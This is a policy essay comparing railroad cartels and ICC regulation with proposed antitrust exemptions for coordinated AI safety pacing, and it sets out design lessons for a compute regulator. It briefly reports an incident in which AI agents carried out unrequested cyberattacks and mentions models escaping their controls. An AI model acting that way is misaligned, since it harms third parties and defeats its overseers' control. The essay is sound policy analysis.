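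The Sherman Act of 1890 then banned contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and the government sued the association. The railroads argued that Congress had not meant the Act to cover them, and that their agreement only kept rates reasonable in an industry where competition led to ruin. In United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Association (1897), the Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. The majority read the Act as a ban on every restraint of trade, reasonable or not, and said any exception would have to come from Congress.

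Railroads found other ways to limit competition. Some bought shares in their rivals, because two lines under one owner have no reason to undercut each other. Many also kept discussing rates in regional committees called rate bureaus, which the Justice Department rarely challenged until the 1940s.

In 1920 Congress gave the railroads part of what they had asked for. Competing lines could form a pool if the Interstate Commerce Commission found, after a hearing, that it would improve service or save money and would not unduly restrain competition. Every railroad involved had to consent, and the commission set the terms. Railroads rarely used this permission, but from 1925 three lines pooled their passenger trains between Seattle and Portland. The commission's new power over minimum rates prevented rate wars more directly than a pool did.

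Rate bureaus still had no protection. The Justice Department sued the western railroads over theirs in 1944, and the next year the Supreme Court let Georgia sue a group of railroads for allegedly fixing rates that hurt its economy. The railroads went back to Congress, which passed the Reed-Bulwinkle Act in 1948 over President Truman's veto. The commission could now exempt a rate bureau from antitrust law if it found that the bureau's agreement served national transport policy. Each member had to remain free to set its own rate, whatever the bureau decided. The commission could inspect the bureau's records and withdraw its approval.

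That freedom was less useful than it seemed, because a railroad that took a proposed rate cut to the bureau gave its rivals time to match it, and the cut then won little traffic. Bureaus remained central to rate-making until Congress removed most of their antitrust protection between 1976 and 1980. After that, railroads could no longer vote together on the rate for traffic that one of them could carry alone.

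### The request for an AI exemption

Members of Congress were working on an AI exemption before any chief executive made headlines by asking for one. On June 18, 2026, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio offered a version in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026). On July 13, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed a similar amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in that bill. On July 23, Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

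*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and the copying of American models. But the bill also protects agreements to delay or limit AI development, whether or not China is involved.

The fullest case for the bill is Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by supporters who had earlier drafted their own proposal. They argue that company lawyers are too cautious to let researchers at competing firms talk freely about dangers. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that its members had discussed how to identify distillation, but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. A company can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion in advance,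 but an answer often takes months.

Agreements to delay releases pose a harder legal problem. A company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. If several companies agree to hold back their models, they are jointly restricting output, which courts may find illegal without weighing the benefits.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower AI progress. He was worried by AI's growing ability to build its successors and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed that every leading company admit independent evaluators, and that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. He wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need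 government support.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, of OpenAI, had backed the call by September 12. But two days after the essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

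On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies violated the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages for a class of customers. According to Stan, the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

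That inference is weak, because a company that asks whether a plan is legal may simply want to obey the law. Lehane's confirmation is more useful to the plaintiffs, although companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. The lawsuit also affects the case for an exemption, because it supports Just Security's point that reassurance from federal agencies would not protect companies from private plaintiffs. But the companies had worked together for weeks without an exemption, so antitrust law had not deterred all cooperation.

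### Suspicion from regulators and critics

Political leaders mostly told the companies to manage without help. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) collects their responses from the weekend of September 12 and 13. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, told Amodei to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, wanted the private sector to run any slowdown.

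Federal officials were hostile to the exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration accused the companies of "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That report describes a request for a broad exemption, but Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

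Ferguson's suspicion has a precedent, since Albert Fink wanted both federal supervision and legally enforceable rates for his railroads. But asking for both is weak evidence of bad faith, because a company that sincerely feared its competitors' haste would accept either a law that slowed everyone or permission to agree on a slower pace. The administration's position is coherent only if each company is supposed to slow down alone, and competition makes that expensive.

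Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by September 30 six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company can keep such promises without asking its rivals to limit what they sell.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (October 7, 2026), Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption a ruse. They instead proposed a structure for safety talks as a stopgap until Washington offered "real leadership". Such talks could deal with many shared dangers, but an agreement to delay a product would still carry legal risk.

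On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, including prompt answers to companies that describe a plan and ask whether it is lawful. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. The experts were anonymous and the Chamber did not say how many had replied, so their arguments deserve more weight than the number who held each view.

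One of them cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The Court rejected the society's defence that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The case shows why the companies' lawyers might be nervous and why an exemption could be abused.

### Profitable agreements that may still be justified

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that no company would be put at a disadvantage by being cautious, but an agreement to slow down would also protect companies already ahead, including Anthropic.

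A hypothetical example shows why higher profits cannot settle the matter. Two companies each earn $1 billion a year before development costs, and each new generation of models costs a company $300 million. Each company keeps $400 million if both release two generations a year, and $700 million if both release only one. A company that slows down alone loses half its business to its rival and keeps only $200 million, so neither will slow down without an agreement.

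Suppose the slower pace costs customers $500 million a year, because they get better models later, but also reduces the yearly chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $100 billion. If the chance falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, outsiders gain $1 billion a year on average and the agreement is worth having. If it falls only to 1.9 per cent, they gain $100 million, which is much less than customers lose. The companies gain $600 million between them in both cases.

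Railroad pools directly benefited their members. Their defenders, including Hadley, claimed wider benefits too, and shippers could test that claim against the rates they paid. The promised benefit of an AI safety agreement would go largely to people who may never have bought anything from the companies, such as those who would have been harmed by a cyberattack that the agreement prevented. The AI companies' argument for cooperation is therefore potentially much stronger than the railroads' argument, but also harder to check.

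### Telling safety cooperation from a cartel

A regulator can't easily observe the companies' motives or the accidents they prevent, so it needs tests based on the agreement itself. The table compares a private pool, a rate bureau under the 1948 Act and a coordinated delay under the July 23 Senate bill.

| Test | Private pool | Approved rate bureau | Delay under the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
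| What is restricted? | Each line's share of traffic or revenue | Rates, though members may set their own | Developing, testing, releasing or using AI |
| Who may join? | Lines the members accept | Carriers covered by the approved agreement | Companies the participants accept |
| Who sees the terms? | Members, unless they publish them | The commission, which must approve them | The Justice Department, but not the public |
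| Who can end it? | Any member, by leaving | The commission | The participants, or a court |

A safety agreement should specify the danger it addresses and the condition that will end the restriction. For example, companies might agree not to release a model with a certain hacking ability until government testers have examined it. An agreement to release only one model a year would limit competition even if every model were harmless. No safety agreement should cover prices or which company gets a customer's business.

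The Senate bill partly meets this standard. Companies would have to give written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, and reducing the risk would have to be almost their only purpose. The bill explicitly refuses to permit price-fixing, market division and boycotts, but this limit applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to coordinated delays. The requirement of a safety purpose should still exclude ordinary price-fixing. It less clearly excludes boycotts, because companies that agree to limit an early release to trusted partners must decide whom to leave out.

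The proposal also became broader over the summer. The July 13 amendment protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay. Ten days later, the separate bill protected the agreement to delay itself.

Membership also helps distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. A rule that protects the public from a dangerous model should cover every company able to build one, while a cartel may gain by shutting newcomers out. The Senate bill lets any two companies cooperate without requiring them to admit others. According to Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum includes six of the largest companies but no startups, and SpaceXAI is not a member. Any developer that meets published conditions should be able to join a safety agreement, and members should not punish those that stay out, for instance by denying them compute.

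The bill's worst feature is its secrecy rule, which would require officials to withhold every notice of a coordinated delay from the public. Officials have good reason to hide the details of a flaw that criminals could exploit, but they could still publish the companies' names, the activity the companies are restricting and the end date. The bill preserves customers' right to sue over agreements it does not exempt, but that right is of little use if they do not know an agreement exists.

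Amodei's embedded evaluators could show whether companies are keeping their promises. But reliable monitoring would help a cartel just as much, and railroad pools lacked it. The evaluators should therefore report to the government and publish what they safely can, without passing one company's plans to another.

Ending a bad agreement would be slower under the Senate bill than under the railroad laws. The commission had to approve a pool or rate bureau before the exemption applied, whereas AI companies would only have to notify the Justice Department before starting a delay. The bill's exemption has no expiry date. If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove their good faith, which is a safeguard, but a court could take months to decide. Latta's version gave officials more control, because either the attorney general or the FTC could have removed the protection by finding bad faith.

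A law that sets one safety condition for every developer would avoid many of these problems, because companies would not need an antitrust exemption merely to obey it. Congress passed such a law for railroads in 1893, when it gave them all the same deadline to install automatic couplers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

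If Congress takes too long, a temporary exemption would be reasonable. Companies could begin sharing information about dangers at once under the bill's existing limits. A coordinated delay should require Justice Department approval within about a week and expire after 90 days unless officials renew it. That would be long enough for one use supporters have in mind, giving government testers more than the 30 days they get under a voluntary federal review.

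## Design lessons for a compute regulator

A law on access to compute or on AI safety would need an agency to enforce it, and AI companies would try to influence that agency as they already try to influence Congress. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, an early study of the companies' methods by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody from a company that develops general-purpose models.

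Agenda-setting, such as telling officials that regulation would hand China victory in an AI race, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine. Most of the experts worried that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed rules meant to hinder competitors, and two of them doubted that companies were seeking such rules. Most of the experts also thought that the industry had not yet captured American AI policy.

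The sample was small and not random, and the interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence, which may have prompted some answers. One doubter reasoned that AI developers' products were not yet commercially successful, which was no longer true by 2026.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and counted 249 instances. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The count covers what journalists reported, and the researchers did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

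Written comments to federal agencies are easier to measure. An agency that proposes a rule must usually invite comments and consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments of at least two pages on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Commenters often cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them accounted for more than half of these self-citations, and only ten of the 38 were businesses.

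These results count against one theory of capture, that companies overwhelm an agency with technical evidence, but they do not show that AI companies lack influence. The study grouped AI developers with all other businesses, and counting citations misses what a company knows but does not publish. Tran and colleagues also could not tell whether the comments changed any rule, and they note that companies can exert influence in other ways, including through lobbying and the press.

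### Do AI companies want rules that block rivals?

In 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license large AI models. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for Econlib, called this an attempt to shut other firms out of the market "by government fiat". Similar accusations followed in 2026. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reported that Anthropic had given $40 million to a political fund backing pro-regulation candidates, and that some lawmakers suspected a disguised grab for power. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, the investor Joe Lonsdale warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI wanted could create an oligopoly. His warning carries some weight because he owns part of Anthropic and would profit from an oligopoly.

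*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that on November 30, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on AI. Dario Amodei's plan included independent audits and government power to block training or releases. David Sacks called it regulatory capture, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

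The policy researcher Dean Ball had taken the opposite view a year earlier in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), writing that technology companies had been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He was more worried about lawyers, doctors, teachers and banks, who all have reasons to slow AI down. A single central regulator would give them one place to apply pressure. They might demand that a licensed professional check any AI work that competes with their own.

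Ball's generalisation looks weaker after the requests of 2026, but the companies did not act together. Earle reports that in a New York election that year, groups affiliated with Anthropic backed one candidate and a group linked to OpenAI campaigned against him. Some executives may also have wanted a law mainly because they disliked President Trump's improvised crackdown. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reported that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation now considered the crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Railroad presidents had similarly preferred a commission to the harsher bill they feared. Asking for a law also does not guarantee getting one. Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside his company, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

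An agency for compute would therefore have to resist pressure for weak rules and pressure for rules that exclude newcomers. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that one law could both be weak and exclude newcomers if large companies had their existing practices written into it. The law would add nothing to those companies' costs but would force their competitors to adopt the same practices.

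### Separate safety from solvency and price-setting

In 1920 Congress made the ICC responsible for the railroads' earnings. The commission's rate policy later contributed to low earnings, which led railroads to put off track repairs. Yet the ICC usually enforced the safety laws firmly, and the agency that took over this work in 1967 was often lenient with railroads even though it set no rates. The evidence for separating safety regulation from rate regulation is mixed. It more strongly supports the narrower claim that a safety regulator should not have to protect an industry's profits.

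An agency with orders to promote an industry can neglect safety without being captured. Many people blamed capture for the failures of the Minerals Management Service before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and some of its officials had taken bribes. But Wallach describes research by Christopher Carrigan, who found that the agency put energy production first because the public broadly supported doing so.

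If a compute regulator halted work on 100,000 chips for 60 days after a dangerous incident, it would cost the data centre's owner $432 million, at $3 an hour per chip. A safety regulator should consider whether a cheaper precaution would work as well, but it should not tolerate the danger just because the owner is deep in debt. A regulator that was also responsible for the owner's solvency might have to tolerate it.

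Putting access and safety under separate agencies also has a drawback. When Congress moved railroad safety to another department, the ICC lost the investigators who could judge whether a carrier was safe. An official deciding whether a cloud company turned a customer away for a genuine safety reason would need that kind of help every week. A single agency with separate access and safety offices would make that help easier to get than two agencies would, and the safety office would stay independent as long as nobody outside it could overrule its findings.

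### Require equal access before controlling prices

The evidence against minimum prices is strong. The ICC used them to protect railroads from competition with trucks, and later to protect barges from competition with railroads. The evidence on maximum prices is mixed, because they protected captive shippers but held down the railroads' income while costs were rising before the First World War. Equal-treatment rules did less harm, but they needed enforcement. Railroads kept paying rebates through the 1890s, and a railroad that had to carry chlorine could still quote a prohibitively high price until a regulator capped it.

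A compute regulator checking whether a cloud company favors its own AI business over outside developers should look first at who gets chips and how soon. Equal prices would not prove equal treatment. Suppose both pay $4 an hour for a chip that costs $2 to provide. The outside developer spends the full $4, but when the company's own AI business pays, the extra $2 stays within the group, so the group can undercut the developer and still make money. Waiting times are harder to disguise because a chip cannot serve two customers at once.

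The main drawback of this approach is that a cloud company could still overcharge everybody. If new suppliers did not bring prices down, the regulator would have to ask Congress for a price cap or structural separation.

### Make orders binding and court review quick

The evidence for this lesson is strong. Until the Hepburn Act of 1906, railroads could ignore the ICC's orders and hold back their best evidence until a case reached court. Even after its orders became binding, the commission itself could be slow, as it was over the Southern Railway's grain rates.

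For compute, an access order should take effect within days unless a judge suspends it. The court should decide within about a month, using the evidence the agency had. A company that withheld a document from the agency should be allowed to use it in court only with a good excuse.

Fines have to be large relative to the revenue at stake. The Hepburn Act's penalty was $5,000 a day. A cloud company renting out 10,000 chips at $3 an hour takes in $720,000 a day from them, so it might pay a $5,000 daily fine indefinitely to keep the chips for a partner. A penalty set at a multiple of the disputed revenue would avoid this.

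Giving an agency a few effective powers protects against capture better than making it weak. For example, an agency that can order equal service but cannot set a minimum price is of limited use to a cartel. Companies do have more to gain from capturing a powerful agency, and a weak one is harder to turn against competitors. The ICC, for instance, could not hold the western railroads to their rate agreement of 1889. But a weak agency cannot restrain the industry either, and it can still help the companies by calming the public, as Richard Olney saw.

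### Require standard records

The ICC's reports are among its clearest successes. Its early accident figures showed how many men died coupling cars, and uniform accounts made rebates harder to hide. There is strong evidence that standard records help a regulator find problems, but they do not ensure that anyone will fix them, as the long delay over railroad signals showed.

A cloud company would keep a standard record of every large order: the customer, any stake the company holds in that customer, the number and type of chips, the price, and the order and delivery dates. Developers would report training runs above a threshold, including the total operations and the safety tests they had carried out. Both would report serious incidents, such as a theft of model weights or a model that escapes its controls.

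Outsiders cannot supply information such as how long a startup waited for its chips. A university can lack this information even if it cites eight times as much research as a business. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies keep important facts to themselves, and one of their examples was that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

The records would contain trade secrets and attract thieves, so storing them safely would be expensive. Publishing every price quickly could help the three large cloud companies match one another's prices. The agency should keep the full records confidential and publish totals, releasing individual prices only after a delay. It should also expect the first incident figures to look alarming, as railroad injury figures did after the reporting law of 1910.

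### Keep incumbents out of licensing decisions

The evidence against letting regulators restrict entry to an industry is strong. After 1935 the ICC let established truckers contest a newcomer's application, and airline regulation was stricter still. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new trunk carrier (a main airline) in 40 years.

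Economic licensing is only an analogy for safety licensing, because the agencies that ran it asked whether the market had room for another company, not whether the company was dangerous. Still, safety rules can also protect established companies from competition. Wallach points out that Philip Morris lobbied in the 2000s for federal regulation of tobacco, and thinks it may well have wanted protection from upstart competitors.

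Strict licensing of AI developers could make people safer but also protect incumbents. Suppose each developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, independently of the others. Ten developers together have a 9.6 per cent chance of causing at least one, and five have a 4.9 per cent chance. A licence that excluded half the industry would nearly halve the danger, but a licence that halved each developer's risk would reduce it just as much and keep all ten in business. The agency should try to reduce each developer's risk by holding every applicant to the same published safety standard. Competitors could submit evidence that an applicant is dangerous, but not that the market already has enough developers. No grandfather clause should exempt companies already in business.

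Such a licence would still favour large companies. If applying costs $5 million, that adds about 2 per cent to the price of a training run of 10²⁶ operations and 24 per cent to one of 10²⁵. The government could narrow the difference by paying for testing facilities that small developers could use cheaply. The agency would also have to inspect more companies than if it licensed only a few, and it might miss an unsafe one.

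### Pay for independent experts and opposing voices

The ICC was more willing to oppose the railroads on safety, where organised workers kept up the pressure, than on rates, where shippers had lost interest. This supports paying someone to argue against the regulated companies, but the evidence is mixed because safety and rate regulation also differed in other ways. Such an opponent can also be wrong, as Louis Brandeis may have been in 1910 about how much the railroads could save.

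A regulator needs expertise most when its subject is complicated. Wallach describes a mathematical model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which companies that understand a complex field better than their regulator can in effect dictate the rules. The model assumes that an agency can learn the truth if it spends enough, which Wallach doubts. Even so, a compute regulator would learn more with its own chips and engineers than by relying on the companies' tests.

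Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, finding research money that does not come from industry, and involving outside groups while a law is being drafted. Most of their experts doubted that disclosure rules alone would do much. Tighter limits on officials who want to join the industry might help, but would also deter some of the people an agency most needs to hire.

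Funding is the harder problem. Ball notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls on chip exports, often had support from both parties but still lacked adequate funding and modern computer systems. He proposes that the government instead authorise several competing private regulators. Developers that chose to join one would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Private regulators might well hire faster, but developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but nobody has tested them at the frontier of AI. The ICC's record offers only a distant precedent for private regulation, from 1893, when the railroads' own association chose the height of couplers.

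A small levy could pay for a public agency. If a million chips are busy 70 per cent of the time, a charge of one cent per chip-hour raises about $61 million a year and adds a third of 1 per cent to a price of $3. But fees can give an industry influence over its regulator. According to Wallach, Daniel Carpenter found that fees from drug companies had given the industry a way to shape the debate on drug regulation, which led to hurried and lax reviews. Congress should therefore fix the levy for several years, without negotiating it with the companies or tying it to the speed of approvals.

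Part of the money should go to a public advocate who can inspect the agency's records, bring complaints and appeal against its decisions. Carpenter and Moss include a study of similar consumer programmes in insurance regulation. The advocate should represent AI customers and people an accident might harm, but not every profession that wants less competition from AI, because public money would then fund the lobbying that worries Ball.

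### Review thresholds on a fixed schedule

Railroad history provides little more than an analogy for updating compute rules as technology changes, because couplers and track changed slowly. The best precedent is the ICC's authority to raise the required share of cars with power brakes, which it used twice without a new law.

The stronger argument against fixed thresholds comes from AI. A fixed threshold can miss powerful systems, as Jared Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models showed. Ball describes the opposite failure, in which the frontier advances and a threshold that once covered only the leading companies comes to cover small ones that cannot afford to comply. He would regulate frontier companies as a whole rather than individual models, which would partly avoid these problems but still require a definition of a frontier company.

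*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws written for one technology tend to stay unchanged, because changing a rule is so slow and legally risky that agencies stop trying. Dickinson would rely instead on general law, such as the rules on fraud and on compensation for injury. Those rules adapt well, but they mostly apply after somebody has been harmed, so they offer poor protection against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

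A safety threshold should stay in force until the agency replaces it. If it expired automatically, companies that dislike it could obstruct its renewal and wait for it to lapse. The law should require the agency to publish a decision on the threshold every year, and allow lawsuits if the agency misses the deadline. Measures that restrict competition, such as a licensing scheme or an approved agreement to delay a model, should expire unless the agency renews them, so that the companies they protect have to keep making the case for them.

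Annual review would bring lobbying every year. It would also make planning harder for developers, although the agency could reduce this problem by exempting training runs already under way.

### One agency and two cases

An agency built on these lessons would have a small board. Like ICC commissioners, its members would serve fixed, staggered terms and hold no shares in the industry. Four offices would handle most of the agency's work.

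| Office | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Orders a supplier to end an unfair refusal, delay or difference in terms | Cannot set prices or decide whether a customer is dangerous |
| Safety | Licenses the riskiest training, reviews safety refusals, investigates incidents | Cannot consider the industry's profits or the number of competitors |
| Records | Sets standard forms, audits them and publishes totals | Cannot release trade secrets |
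| Public advocate | Brings complaints and appeals | Cannot issue orders |

Suppose a startup orders 1,000 chips for three months, and the cloud company tells it to wait five months. A week later, an AI developer partly owned by the cloud company orders 4,000 chips and receives them within days. The startup complains to the access office, which obtains the order records in three days.

The cloud company replies that its partner signed for a full year, which could be a fair reason to serve the partner first, since long contracts are worth more. But the records show that two unrelated customers also signed for a year and each waited four months. Contract length does not explain the difference, and the company offers no other reason.

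Three weeks after the complaint, the access office orders the company to give the startup the next 1,000 chips that become free, on the terms it offers other three-month customers. Those chips earn $72,000 a day, and the penalty for disobeying is three times that. The company appeals, but the startup keeps its place while a judge reviews the file and rules within a month. Meanwhile, the public advocate asks the agency to audit the company's whole queue, because customers who depend on one supplier may be afraid to complain.

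In the second case, a security firm wants to rent 3,000 H100s for 30 days to train a model that finds flaws in software. At 40 per cent of full speed, the job would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, too few to need a licence even under a threshold of 10²⁵. The cloud company, which also sells security software, refuses. It says that criminals could use the model to break into computers, and sends its evidence to the safety office within a week.

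The safety office finds that the firm's largest shareholder is a company with undisclosed owners. That justifies a refusal for now, whatever the cloud company's motive. The office lets the refusal stand and gives the firm two weeks to identify the owners. The firm does so, and the only owner is an ordinary pension fund.

The office then orders the cloud company to provide the chips on two conditions. An independent tester must examine the model before anyone outside the firm can use it, and the firm must report any flaw to the software's maker before telling others. The cloud company is legally protected if somebody later misuses the model, because it followed the agency's order.

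The access office has been checking how the cloud company treats its own staff, and finds that the company's security team trained a similar model the previous year without an outside test. The safety office applies the same two conditions to that model, and the access office opens a case on whether the company enforces its safety policy only against competitors. If the firm had refused to name its owners, the access office could not have ordered the cloud company to serve it, even with strong evidence that the cloud company had a commercial motive.
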